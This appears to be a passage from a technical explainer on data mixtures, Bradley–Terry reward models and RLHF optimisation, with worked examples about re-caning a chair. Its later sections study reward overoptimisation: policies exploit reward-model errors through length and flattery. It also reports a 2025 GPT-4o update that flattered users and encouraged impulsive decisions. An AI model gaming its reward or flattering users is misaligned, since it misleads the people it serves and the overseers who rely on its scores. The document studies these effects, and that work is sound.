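For a single task, this formula is also minimized by putting all the data into one group, because the sum in the exponent is linear. But the team fits the formula separately to each of 52 tasks and minimizes the average prediction. The best group differs between tasks, so the result can be a mixture of groups.

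Chen and colleagues also add two safeguards. The first limits how many times the mixture can repeat any group. With a limit of four, a group of 100 billion tokens can supply at most 400 billion tokens, or 6.7% of a 6-trillion-token run. The second is a KL penalty for moving away from the natural proportions of the data. Without it, the search exploits errors in the regression, and the mixture with the lowest predicted loss produced worse 1-billion-parameter models than a mixture chosen with the penalty.

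### Clustering and repeated search in CLIMB

RegMix starts from sources with known labels, which a web crawl lacks. *CLIMB* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2025), an NVIDIA method also known as Nemotron-CLIMB, uses k-means to create groups of documents. It sorts document embeddings into 1,000 clusters, keeps 240 based on fastText quality scores, and merges those whose centers are close together. The paper gives the final number of clusters as 16 in one place and 21 in another.

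The search for a mixture has three rounds. The first trains proxy models on 64 random mixtures and fits boosted trees to the results. The second trains 32 more proxy models on mixtures drawn from those the trees predict will do best, then refits the trees to all the results so far. The third does the same with 16 more. The method uses a larger share of its runs on promising mixtures than RegMix does.

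To compare methods, the team took a 1-billion-parameter model already trained on 10 trillion tokens and trained it on 40 billion more. They chose CLIMB's mixture using validation questions from PIQA, ARC-Easy and HellaSwag. The table separates these three tests from three others that the search did not use.

| Mixture | Three target tests | Three other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 69.1% | 46.8% |
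| DoReMi | 70.3% | 48.1% |
| RegMix | 70.4% | 48.3% |
| CLIMB | 71.6% | 49.2% |

The gain over RegMix was 1.2 points on the target tests and 0.9 on the others, so it does not come only from fitting the targets. But one of the other tests is the harder part of ARC, which is closely related to ARC-Easy. Splitting the same number of runs over two rounds instead of three lowered the six-test average from 60.4% to 60.1%, a difference that could easily be noise. The number of clusters also had little effect.

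### Transfer from small models to large ones

All of these searches assume that the best mixture for a small model is also among the best for a large one. Liu and colleagues call this rank invariance, and they support it with a correlation of 0.97 between predictions from tiny models and results at 1 billion parameters. *Domain2Vec* (2025) also reports nearly unchanged rankings between models with 83 million and 1.6 billion parameters, though only for mixtures of two datasets. The rankings differed greatly between validation sets, so the choice of validation set may matter more than the size of the small model.

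In CLIMB, proxies with 62 million parameters led to an average of 60.1%, close to the 60.4% with 350 million. In *MergeMix* (2026), a mixture chosen with an 8-billion-parameter model beat a manually tuned one on a 16-billion-parameter model. The larger model is only twice the size, and the experiment did not include a mixture optimized directly for it.

Proxy models can also be too small. Chen and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.73 between models with 1 million and 1 billion parameters, compared with about 0.89 or more for proxies of at least 15 million. This seems to contradict RegMix, but Chen and colleagues inspected its code and found that its "1M" models had closer to 15 million parameters. Part of the discrepancy may be that RegMix did not count embeddings, which make up most of a model that small.

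A high correlation over random mixtures also shows only that small models can separate good mixtures from bad ones, whereas a developer needs to know which good mixture is best. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) provides evidence that the best mixture changes with scale. The best fixed mixture for a model with 122 million parameters trained on 10 billion tokens did worse at larger scales than a mixture extrapolated from small runs. The extrapolated mixture matched one from an earlier method that had used results at the target size.

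Training settings may be another source of error. Proxy experiments usually use the same settings for every mixture, although the best settings can differ between mixtures. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) finds that conclusions from small models transfer better when the models are trained with very low learning rates, which make each training step smaller.

Small proxy runs are therefore reasonable for ruling out poor mixtures but less reliable for fine adjustments. A developer with enough compute can run proxies at several sizes and extrapolate the best shares. The best shares may also change during a single training run. *Small Models Scout Bottleneck Order for Large-Model Data Control* (2026) describes an extension called RegMix-D, which uses the loss curves of proxy models to plan a mixture that changes as training proceeds.

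## The Bradley–Terry reward model

The filters and mixing methods described so far choose the text that a model learns from. In RLHF, developers also need a score for each answer the model writes. They usually get it by fitting the Bradley–Terry model to people's choices between pairs of answers. The Bradley–Terry model relies on strong assumptions about how people judge, and it combines conflicting opinions in a way that is easy to overlook.

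### From psychology to language models

In 1927, the psychologist Louis Thurstone modeled comparisons by assuming that each item has a fixed value, which people perceive with random errors. Two years later, the mathematician Ernst Zermelo used a slightly different formula to rate the players in a tournament. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently derived the same formula as Zermelo in 1952, according to a survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, and the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

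*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied the model to simulated robots and Atari games. The goal was to train behavior that is hard to define with a formula, such as a backflip. Contractors watched pairs of clips lasting one to two seconds and chose the better clip, taking three to five seconds per pair. A neural network learned from these choices to assign a reward to each moment, and a clip's score was the sum of its rewards. The contractors judged less than 1% of the agent's experience, and the network supplied the rewards for the rest.

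*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts and released about 65,000 comparisons. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large trained only to imitate the human-written summaries. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to general instructions for OpenAI's InstructGPT models. Its reward model was trained on rankings of answers to 33,000 prompts.

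### Deriving the formula from annotator bias

Suppose an annotator compares answers A and B, which have true values r_A and r_B. The annotator's impression of each answer is its value plus a personal bias b, and the better impression wins. A therefore wins if

r_A + b_A > r_B + b_B

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) shows that biases must be independent and follow a Gumbel distribution to lead to the Bradley–Terry model. This distribution is a skewed bell curve in which large positive values are more common than large negative ones. A Gumbel bias is below t with probability exp(−e^(−t)).

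Let d be the difference r_A − r_B. For a given b_A, answer A wins if b_B is below d + b_A, which has probability exp(−e^(−d − b_A)). Averaging over all values of b_A, with u standing for e^(−b_A), gives

P(A beats B) = ∫₀^∞ e^(−u) × e^(−u e^(−d)) du = 1/(1 + e^(−d)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Thurstone's model assumes Gaussian biases instead. The difference between two Gaussian biases is also Gaussian, so the probability that A is preferred to B is Φ(r_A − r_B), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and the scores are measured in standard deviations of that difference. The table compares the two models, with Thurstone's scaled to give the same probability as Bradley–Terry for a score difference of 1.

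| Score difference | Bradley–Terry | Thurstone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 89.1% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 96.8% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 99.9% |

The curves are close except when the two scores are very different, where Thurstone's model gives the lower-scoring answer a much smaller chance of winning. Mistaken labels therefore have more influence on a Thurstone fit. If an answer wins despite scoring 10 lower, the loss is 10 under Bradley–Terry and about 22 under the scaled Thurstone model. Sun and colleagues cite a better fit to data and mathematical convenience as the usual reasons for preferring Bradley–Terry.

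In this derivation, each annotator's choice is fixed, and the randomness comes from which annotator sees the pair. Sun and colleagues point out that the same formula follows if the comparison itself is random, so that one person might choose differently on another day. The data look the same in both cases, so a 60% win rate could reflect a close call for everyone or a firm disagreement between two groups.

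### A worked example

Suppose a simple reward model scores two answers that explain how to re-cane a chair. Its two features are the share of the necessary steps that an answer includes, weighted 2, and the share of the text that is filler, weighted −0.5.

| | Steps included | Filler | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Answer B | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Difference | 0.4 | −0.4 | 1.0 |

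The predicted chance that an annotator prefers A is σ(1.0) = 0.731. The loss is −ln 0.731 = 0.313 if the annotator chooses A and 1.313 if the annotator chooses B.

The score difference is also the weighted sum of the feature differences: 2 × 0.4 + (−0.5) × (−0.4) = 1.0. Fitting the weights is therefore a logistic regression on the bottom row of the table, an approach Springall introduced in 1973.

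Adding 5 to both scores gives 6.2 and 5.2, but the difference, the probability and the loss stay the same. Features of the prompt alone have no effect either. A feature for "the question is about furniture" has the same value for both answers, so it cancels out and the data cannot determine its weight.

This makes it risky to compare scores across prompts. Annotators normally compare answers to the same prompt, so the model could add one constant to every answer about chairs and another to every answer about taxes without changing the loss. A chair answer scoring 6.2 is therefore not necessarily better than a tax answer scoring 1.2. The constants aren't completely arbitrary, because the same network scores both answers, but the annotators' comparisons don't test them.

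Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written summaries averaged 0, and Ouyang and colleagues did the same with example answers written by contractors. This sets the overall average but leaves any differences between prompts unchanged. During reinforcement learning, Nemotron-Cascade subtracts the mean score of several answers to the same prompt, which removes any constant shared by the scores for that prompt.

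The size of the difference between two scores does have a meaning. A difference of one unit always corresponds to odds of about 2.7 to 1, or about 174 Elo points in chess. Doubling both scores in the example would double their difference and raise the predicted probability from 0.731 to 0.881.

### The transformer with a scalar head

A modern reward model learns its own features, because training adjusts the whole transformer. A language model normally ends with an output layer that turns its last hidden state, a long list of numbers, into a score for every token in the vocabulary. To make a reward model, developers replace this layer with a scalar head, which computes one weighted sum of the same numbers. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA has a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, so a scalar head for it needs only 4,096 weights.

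The head usually takes the hidden state of the answer's last token as input. In a GPT-style model, each token's representation depends only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's representation can depend on the whole prompt and answer.

Stiennon and colleagues built their reward model from a model already fine-tuned to write summaries, adding a head with random weights. Ouyang and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model even for their 175-billion-parameter language model, because the smaller size saved compute and training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable.

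### One comparison per answer

Bradley and Terry's original problem was to rank a fixed set of items that are repeatedly compared with each other. Chatbot arenas, where people compare the answers of two anonymous models, pose a similar problem. Sun and colleagues cite one with 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. That is enough to estimate a separate score for each model from the comparisons alone.

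A preference dataset for RLHF typically compares each answer with only one other, so N answers give N/2 comparisons. Estimating a separate score for each answer takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons. With 100,000 answers, the dataset has 50,000 comparisons, while N log N is about 1.2 million.

Fitting a separate score to each answer would not work. If A beat B in their only comparison, the best fit would make A's score infinitely higher than B's, and neither score could be compared with those in other pairs. The model would also have no score for an answer written later, and reinforcement learning requires scores for new answers. Computing scores from features of the answers solves both problems. If answers with complete instructions tend to win in thousands of unrelated pairs, the model can give a high score to a new answer with complete instructions. Sports analysts similarly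 use a team's budget or players to predict its results before it has played.

Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network can learn the right probabilities from such sparse data if the true reward is a smooth function of the answer's embedding. Ignoring logarithmic factors, their upper bound on the error is proportional to n^(−s/(s + d)), where n is the number of comparisons, d is the number of dimensions in the embedding and s measures smoothness. With s = 10 and d = 4,096, ten times as many comparisons would lower this bound by only about 0.6%. The theorem therefore justifies the method in principle but doesn't explain why tens of thousands of comparisons are enough in practice. The reason is presumably that people's preferences depend on far fewer than 4,096 directions in the embedding.

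### Testing the assumptions

The formula assumes that noise has the same scale for every pair and every annotator, and that noise hardly matters when one answer is far better. But annotators can still misread an answer or click the wrong button. Christiano et al. allowed for this by assuming that 10% of choices were random, which changes the probability to 0.9 × σ(d) + 0.05. For a difference of 5, the predicted probability falls from 99.3% to 94.4%, and the loss from a mistaken label falls from 5.0 to 2.9. Stiennon et al. and Ouyang et al. used the formula without this correction.

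The model also assumes that preferences are transitive, so if people prefer A to B and B to C, they must prefer A to C. A group can violate this even if each member is consistent. Suppose one annotator ranks three answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This is a Condorcet cycle, and no set of scores can reproduce it.

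With equal data on all three pairs, the fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts 50% for every pair instead of 67%. If the dataset contains only A–B and B–C comparisons, the fit predicts that A beats C 80% of the time, although the true figure is 33%. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) makes the general point that the fitted reward depends on which pairs the dataset includes.

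It is unclear how common such cycles are in real preference data. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that they become almost certain as the pool of annotators grows. But that result must depend on the assumed preferences and the number of answers. With three answers and every ranking equally likely, even a very large group has a cycle only about 9% of the time. Real annotators also tend to agree with each other more than they would if their rankings were random.

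Preferences without cycles can still violate the Bradley–Terry model, as *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) notes. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, each pair has a score difference of about 1. The difference between A and C is then about 2, so the model predicts that A beats C 88% of the time. If A actually beats C 75% of the time, scores can still rank the three answers correctly but can't match all three probabilities.

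The noise in comparisons is often not independent either. To save time, Ouyang and colleagues had annotators rank between four and nine answers at once, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs. If an annotator judged three equally good answers in independent pairs, the results would form a cycle (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A) a quarter of the time, but a ranking cannot contain a cycle. The 36 pairs therefore contain less information than 36 separate judgements.

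When the team shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted after a single pass over the data, because each answer appeared in up to eight pairs. Training on all the pairs from one prompt together prevented the overfitting and saved compute, since the model had to process each answer only once.

Biases that annotators share do not average out, so the reward model learns them as part of the reward. Stiennon and colleagues found that differences in length explained about a third of their 6.7-billion-parameter model's advantage over one trained only by imitation. Some of that advantage from length may be legitimate, because a longer summary can cover more of the post.

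Disagreement between annotators limits how accurate a reward model can be. In the InstructGPT project, annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. In the summarization project, researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, and annotators agreed with researchers 77% of the time. If two people judge a pair independently and each prefers A with probability p, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². At an agreement rate of 73%, even a perfect reward model could predict one person's choice only 73% to 84% of the time, depending on how p varies across pairs.

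These rates do not show whether people disagree because the answers are close in quality or because their preferences differ. Asking the same people to judge some pairs twice would help separate these causes, since a person with a firm preference should usually make the same choice again.

### How the fit combines conflicting preferences

If disagreements reflect real differences in values, a single score has to favor some people over others. The Bradley–Terry loss contains an implicit rule for this, which Halpern and colleagues explain for an ideal case with unlimited data and a separate score for every answer. At the lowest loss, each answer's average predicted win rate against the other candidates equals its actual average win rate. Since the predicted rate rises with the score, the scores rank answers by how often each one beats a randomly drawn candidate. The Borda count, an 18th-century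 voting rule, produces the same ranking.

The Borda count can go against the majority. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five people and three colors. Two people rank them red, green, blue, and the other three rank them blue, red, green. Blue beats each of the other colors by three votes to two. But red wins seven individual comparisons, blue six and green two, so red has the highest Borda count. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to these votes gives scores of 1.55 for red, 1.24 for blue and 0 for green.

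| Preference | Actual share | Bradley–Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Red over green | 100% | 82% |
| Blue over red | 60% | 42% |
| Blue over green | 60% | 78% |

The fit gets the majority between blue and red wrong because it also has to account for the votes on green. The result depends on how often green appears, even if nobody's opinion changes. If red and blue are equally common among the candidates, blue gets the highest score when green makes up less than a fifth of them, and red does when green makes up more.

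This matters in practice because language models often produce many versions of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues call these approximate clones and warn that their number can affect the scores of unrelated answers.

Comparisons also lose information about how strongly people feel. Suppose answer B includes a safety warning that answer A leaves out. For 90% of people, A is better by 0.5, and for the other 10%, who need the warning, B is better by 10. If their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, A wins 56% of comparisons and gets the higher score, although B is better by 0.55 on average. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists the loss of rare but important preferences among the likely effects of this kind of averaging. It also warns that annotators who understand how their labels are combined could choose them to influence the result.

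A reward model with limited features can contradict a unanimous preference. Suppose its only feature is length. Everyone prefers a long, complete answer to either of two short ones, and prefers the shorter of those two to the other. The best fit gives length a positive weight because of the long answer, so the model ranks the two short answers in the wrong order. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, prove that a linear reward model can make this kind of error even if each annotator's own preferences follow a weighted sum of the same features. The proof covers many loss functions besides Bradley–Terry. It doesn't show that such errors are common, though, and a large transformer has many more features to work with.

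### Replies to the criticism

One reply is that the Borda count is a reasonable rule. In the color example, nobody ranks red last, but two of the five people rank blue last. A company that wants one assistant to be acceptable to nearly everyone might prefer red. Critics respond that the rule tends to favor bland answers over distinctive ones.

No other rule would satisfy every reasonable demand. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) applies Arrow's theorem to RLHF. The theorem shows that with three or more options, no method of combining rankings can always follow unanimous preferences, rank each pair only by people's views on that pair, and avoid letting one person decide the result. The stronger criticism is therefore that developers should choose a rule openly, knowing which demands it fails to meet.

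Results from voting theory also may not fully apply to reward models, a question that Dai and Fleisig (2024) examine in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*. An election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a reward model has to generalize from a few annotators and prompts to new users, questions and answers. The link to the Borda count is exact only with complete data and unrestricted scores.

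*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* cites a different defense from 2025. When only one person labels each pair, RLHF follows the majority on each pair and picks an answer that beats all others, if one exists. This is weak reassurance, because the "majority" on a pair with one label is one person's opinion.

According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers collect several labels per pair and keep only the majority's choice. This replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks each answer by how many others it beats in a majority vote. Blue would then win in the color example, but the labels would no longer show that the vote was close.

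A weighted version of the loss reduces the effect of clones by giving less weight to answers with many close neighbors, but the developer has to decide how to measure closeness. Developers can also train a separate reward model for each group of annotators, though they then have to decide which model to use for which user.

Nash learning from human feedback predicts which of two answers people would prefer, rather than giving each answer a single score. It then looks for a policy that no other policy can beat more than half the time. This policy always answers blue in the color example, and gives each of the three answers a third of the time in the Condorcet cycle.

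Nash learning also has a better worst-case guarantee. Let η measure how sharply people's choices follow their true preferences. Without a KL penalty, Bradley–Terry learning can produce a policy whose average benefit to people is a factor of about η below the best possible. With Nash learning, the factor is at most about η/2 for large η, and no rule can guarantee a better one from pairwise comparisons. These worst-case results don't show how much either method loses on ordinary preference data.

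### QuRating and the scoring of web pages

The Bradley–Terry model can also help choose text for pre-training. *QuRating* (Wettig, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-3.5 to compare 250,000 pairs of text passages on each of four criteria: writing style, facts and trivia, educational value, and the expertise needed to understand them. The team presented each pair in both orders and averaged the results, because the order can bias a language model's choice.

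FineWeb-Edu's teacher model grades one page at a time, but Wettig and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 was better at comparing documents than grading them one at a time. They ranked ten documents by writing style themselves and measured how well GPT-3.5's judgements matched their ranking, with 1 being a perfect match. Its comparisons scored 0.79, and its grades from 1 to 10 scored 0.61. The test was very small, and the advantage may not hold for stronger models.

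The averaged judgements are probabilities, so the training data partly records how clear each preference was. If GPT-3.5 prefers one passage 80% of the time, the loss is lowest at a score difference of ln 4, or 1.39. A transformer with 1.3 billion parameters and one scalar head per criterion learned the scores, then rated a collection of 260 billion tokens. These scores are easier to compare than those of a reward model for answers, because the pairs come from across the whole collection and involve no prompt, so all pages share one scale.

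Wettig and colleagues scaled the scores to a standard deviation of 1 and drew pages without replacement, with probability proportional to e^(s/τ), where s is the page's score. Raising τ moves the selection from only the top pages toward a random sample. With τ = 2, a page two standard deviations above the average is about 2.7 times as likely to be drawn as an average page. They show that this sampling has nearly the same effect as training a model on random pages and then using RLHF to make it write highly rated text, with τ as the strength of the KL penalty.

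The team trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on 30 billion tokens chosen in different ways. The table shows perplexity on held-out text from the same collection.

| Selection | Perplexity | Average on ten tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.96 | 44.9% |
| DSIR, aimed at Wikipedia | 10.67 | 42.9% |
| Writing style, τ = 2 | 8.90 | 45.0% |
| Educational value, top pages only | 10.59 | 46.7% |
| Educational value, τ = 2 | 8.91 | 46.7% |
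| Random, 50% more tokens | 8.46 | 46.8% |

Educational value was the most useful criterion, and selecting for polished writing barely helped. Keeping only the top pages gave the same average score as sampling with τ = 2, but much worse perplexity. Sampling also improved results on all ten tasks, while keeping only the top pages made at least one worse.

The paper likens the gain from selecting data by educational value to that from training on 50% more data. This holds for the task average, but perplexity improved far more with the extra data. At this scale, rating the collection also took longer than the extra training would have. Each training run took about 200 hours on an H100 graphics card, so 50% more training would take about 100 hours, while the rating took 520.

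The scores are also biased. Some pages with high educational scores were about schools or universities but taught nothing. Wettig and colleagues also used the method to select 10% of a separate set of web pages with known topics and authors. Selecting for educational value kept 16% of the pages about research and universities but only 7% of those about furniture and jewelry. Selecting for required expertise kept 6% of the pages by people who described themselves as crafters. A guide to re-caning chairs would therefore probably be less likely to be kept than under random selection. The differences were much larger when the team kept only the top-scoring pages.

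## Optimising a language model against a learned reward

A reward model only scores answers. The language model still has to learn to write answers that score well, and with too much training it also learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Developers commonly limit this with the KL penalty described earlier.

### The objective and its optimum

For one prompt, let π_ref(y) be the probability that the starting model gives the answer y, and let π(y) be the probability under the policy. RLHF looks for the policy with the highest value of

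J = expected r(y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where r(y) is the learned reward and β is the strength of the penalty, called τ in the earlier example. Written out as a sum over answers, this is

J = Σ π(y) × [r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y))]

The best policy has a simple form:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the sum of π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) over all possible answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the optimum, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

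r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β ln Z

Substituting this into J gives

J = β ln Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals π*.

Suppose a user asks how to re-cane a chair, and the starting model gives a vague reply with probability 0.9 and a full guide with probability 0.1. The vague reply has a reward of 0 and the guide has a reward of 2. With β = 1, their weights are 0.9 × e^0 = 0.9 and 0.1 × e^2 = 0.74, so the guide's probability rises to 0.74/1.64 = 0.45. With β = 0.5, the guide's weight is 0.1 × e^4 = 5.46 and its probability is 0.86.

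Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt multiplies all the weights by the same factor, so the optimum doesn't change. It therefore doesn't matter here that the Bradley–Terry loss leaves this constant undetermined for each prompt. QuRating samples web pages with the same exponential weighting. A data filter can compute a weight for every page in a collection, but a 100-token answer from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10^470 possible versions. That is too many to compute Z, so developers approach the optimum by sampling.

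### Policy gradients from REINFORCE to GRPO

Ronald Williams published the basic method, REINFORCE, in 1992. The slope of π(y) with respect to any of the model's weights equals π(y) times the slope of ln π(y). The slope of the expected reward is therefore an average over the policy's own answers:

slope of J = average of R(y) × slope of ln π(y)

Here R(y) is the answer's reward minus its penalty, r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)). Each sampled answer therefore becomes more or less likely in proportion to its R(y).

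If a single weight controls the guide's probability p through a sigmoid in the chair example, the average slope is p(1 − p) times the difference in R between the two answers. At the start, this is 0.1 × 0.9 × 2 = 0.18, so p rises. As p rises, the penalty lowers R for the guide and raises it for the vague reply. With β = 1, both have an R of 0.49 when p reaches 0.45. The slope is then zero, and training stops at the optimum from the formula. A real language model only gets close to the optimum, because it learns from a limited number of samples.

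REINFORCE is noisy. If all rewards are positive, it makes every sampled answer more likely, even the poor ones, and the difference between good and poor answers emerges only after many samples. Subtracting a baseline, such as the average reward, reduces the noise without changing the average gradient.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), published in 2017, trains a second network to predict this baseline and limits each update. With a typical limit of 20%, once the new policy makes a good answer 1.2 times as likely as the previous policy did, a further increase in that batch does not improve the objective. InstructGPT and Llama 2 used PPO. Liu and colleagues count its heavy resource use among its main weaknesses, because it needs new samples throughout training as well as the second network.

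Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, removes the second network. Its baseline is the mean score of a group of answers to the same prompt, as in Nemotron-Cascade. GRPO also divides each answer's difference from the mean by the group's standard deviation, so a group scoring between 1.0 and 1.1 produces updates about as large as a group scoring between 1 and 10. Small and possibly meaningless differences can therefore have a large influence.

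### Best-of-n sampling

Developers can also use a reward model without training the language model further. In best-of-n sampling, the starting model writes n answers and the program returns the one with the highest score. This takes about n times as much computation per answer, so it is more common in research and in preparing training data than in finished products.

The method also moves the distribution of answers away from the starting model. Rank all possible answers by score, and let u be the share that score below a given answer. The best of n draws has that rank with density n × u^(n−1), compared with a density of 1 for a single draw. Averaging the logarithm of this ratio gives the usual estimate of the divergence:

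KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16, this is 2.77 − 0.94 = 1.84 nats. The divergence grows with the logarithm of n, so 1,000 samples give only 5.9 nats and 60,000 give 10.

The estimate assumes that no two answers tie, but the chair example has only two possible answers, so ties are common. Best-of-16 returns the guide unless all 16 draws are vague, so the probability of returning the guide is 1 − 0.9^16 = 0.81. The actual divergence is 1.42 nats.

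### How a small error grows

The optimum increases the probability of any answer with a high score, whether or not the score is accurate. Suppose the starting model in the chair example also produces, once in a thousand times, a long, confident answer with wrong instructions. (The vague reply then has probability 0.899.) This long answer has a true value of −2, but the reward model was trained on nothing like it and gives it a score of 4.

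| β | KL from start | Full guide | Wrong answer | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 10% | 0.1% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 23% | 0.6% | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 44% | 3% | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 2.66 | 58% | 32% | 2.45 | 0.53 |
| 0.25 | 6.61 | 3% | 97% | 3.93 | −1.87 |

The learned reward rises all the way down the table, while the true reward rises and then falls sharply, which is called overoptimisation. Someone who looked only at the learned reward would choose the worst policy in the table. Testing the reward model on ordinary answers would not reveal the error either, because the wrong answer appears only once in a thousand.

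### The 2022 experiment

Using people to measure overoptimisation would take a very large number of judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as a "gold" model and treated its scores as the truth. For each pair of answers, the gold model labelled the one with the higher score as better. The researchers used 90,000 of these comparisons to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

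The gold score first rose and then fell, as in the table above. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the results:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, for example, the best-of-n curve peaks at a gold score of 1 when d = 2, which is a divergence of 4 nats, or about 150 samples. At 9 nats, or about 22,000 samples, the gold score falls to 0.75. The team chose the best-of-n formula from results with up to 1,000 samples, and the formula then correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000. This is much better evidence for the formula than a good fit to existing data would be.

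Larger proxies allowed more optimisation before the gold score fell, and b shrank smoothly as they grew. More comparisons also helped, but proxies of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000. Training on the same comparisons four times instead of once didn't change the gold score, while using four times as many comparisons improved it substantially.

The size of the policy had little effect on overoptimisation. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation, but its score peaked at almost the same divergence as the smaller policy's. The experiment covered only two policy sizes, so it is weak evidence about much larger models.

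Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain. But at equal proxy scores the two methods gave similar results, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. A KL divergence of 10 nats can therefore be safe with one method and excessive with another.

More surprisingly, adding a KL penalty during reinforcement learning raised the proxy score at a given divergence but not the gold score, so it had the same effect as stopping training earlier. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding could depend on their training settings. If it holds more widely, the penalty limits how far the policy moves but does not improve its answers at a given divergence.

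They also consider why the gold score falls at all. As in Leo Gao's earlier study of quality filters, independent random error can't be the whole explanation, because it would only slow the score's rise. They attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the comparisons, where the proxy's patterns no longer hold.

The experiment measures only the difference between a proxy and the model that labeled its data. In real RLHF, the labels can also differ from what people would want on reflection. Reward models may also resemble each other more than any of them resembles a person, which would make the proxies look better than they are.

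### What later studies confirm and revise

Overoptimisation also occurs outside the 2022 setup. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, finds that it persists in reinforcement learning, direct preference optimisation and methods that select among sampled answers.

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, true rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the average gain from any method is at most

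σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

Here K is the KL divergence from the starting model, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The reasoning is that the best of N draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ is on average at most σ√(2 ln N) above the mean, and that M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which only a share p are relevant to the prompt.

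With 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.001, the second term is ln 601 = 6.4, so a divergence above 6.4 nats can't raise the limit further. Nobody can measure p directly, so the formula is more useful for showing how the limit grows than for choosing an exact penalty.

To test the rule, the team used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts, they sampled 8,192 answers, and they found the highest average gold score they could reach by optimising against each proxy. They did this with best-of-n and with the exact optimum from the start of this section, which they approximated by reweighting the samples.

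The peak gold score grew in line with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy and best-of-n, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Each additional comparison therefore helps less than the one before. Going from 300,000 comparisons to 3 million would raise √(ln M) by only 9%.

The evidence for the exact formula is weaker than it looks from these numbers. For the smallest proxy, ln M explained 99.0% of the variation, and it did slightly better than √(ln M) when Aouad and colleagues added noise that changed a third of the labels. The larger proxies favored √(ln M) more clearly. The team increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each. The smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000, so part of the gain may come from the variety of prompts. They did not train a policy by reinforcement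 learning or use human labels.

### Length and flattery

Some errors are easy for a policy to find because they involve simple features of the text. If the answers in the comparisons have 50 to 300 words and the longer one usually wins, the data contain no evidence that 2,000 words is too many. Gao and colleagues had seen optimised policies write very long answers to questions that needed short ones in other experiments with InstructGPT. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that smaller models and models with a smaller KL budget rely more on simple features such as length.

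Flattery is a similar shortcut, since people tend to like answers that agree with them. The best-known case involved GPT-4o, then one of the main models in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing an update on April 25, 2025, and the updated model flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI responded by changing the model's standing instructions on April 27, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

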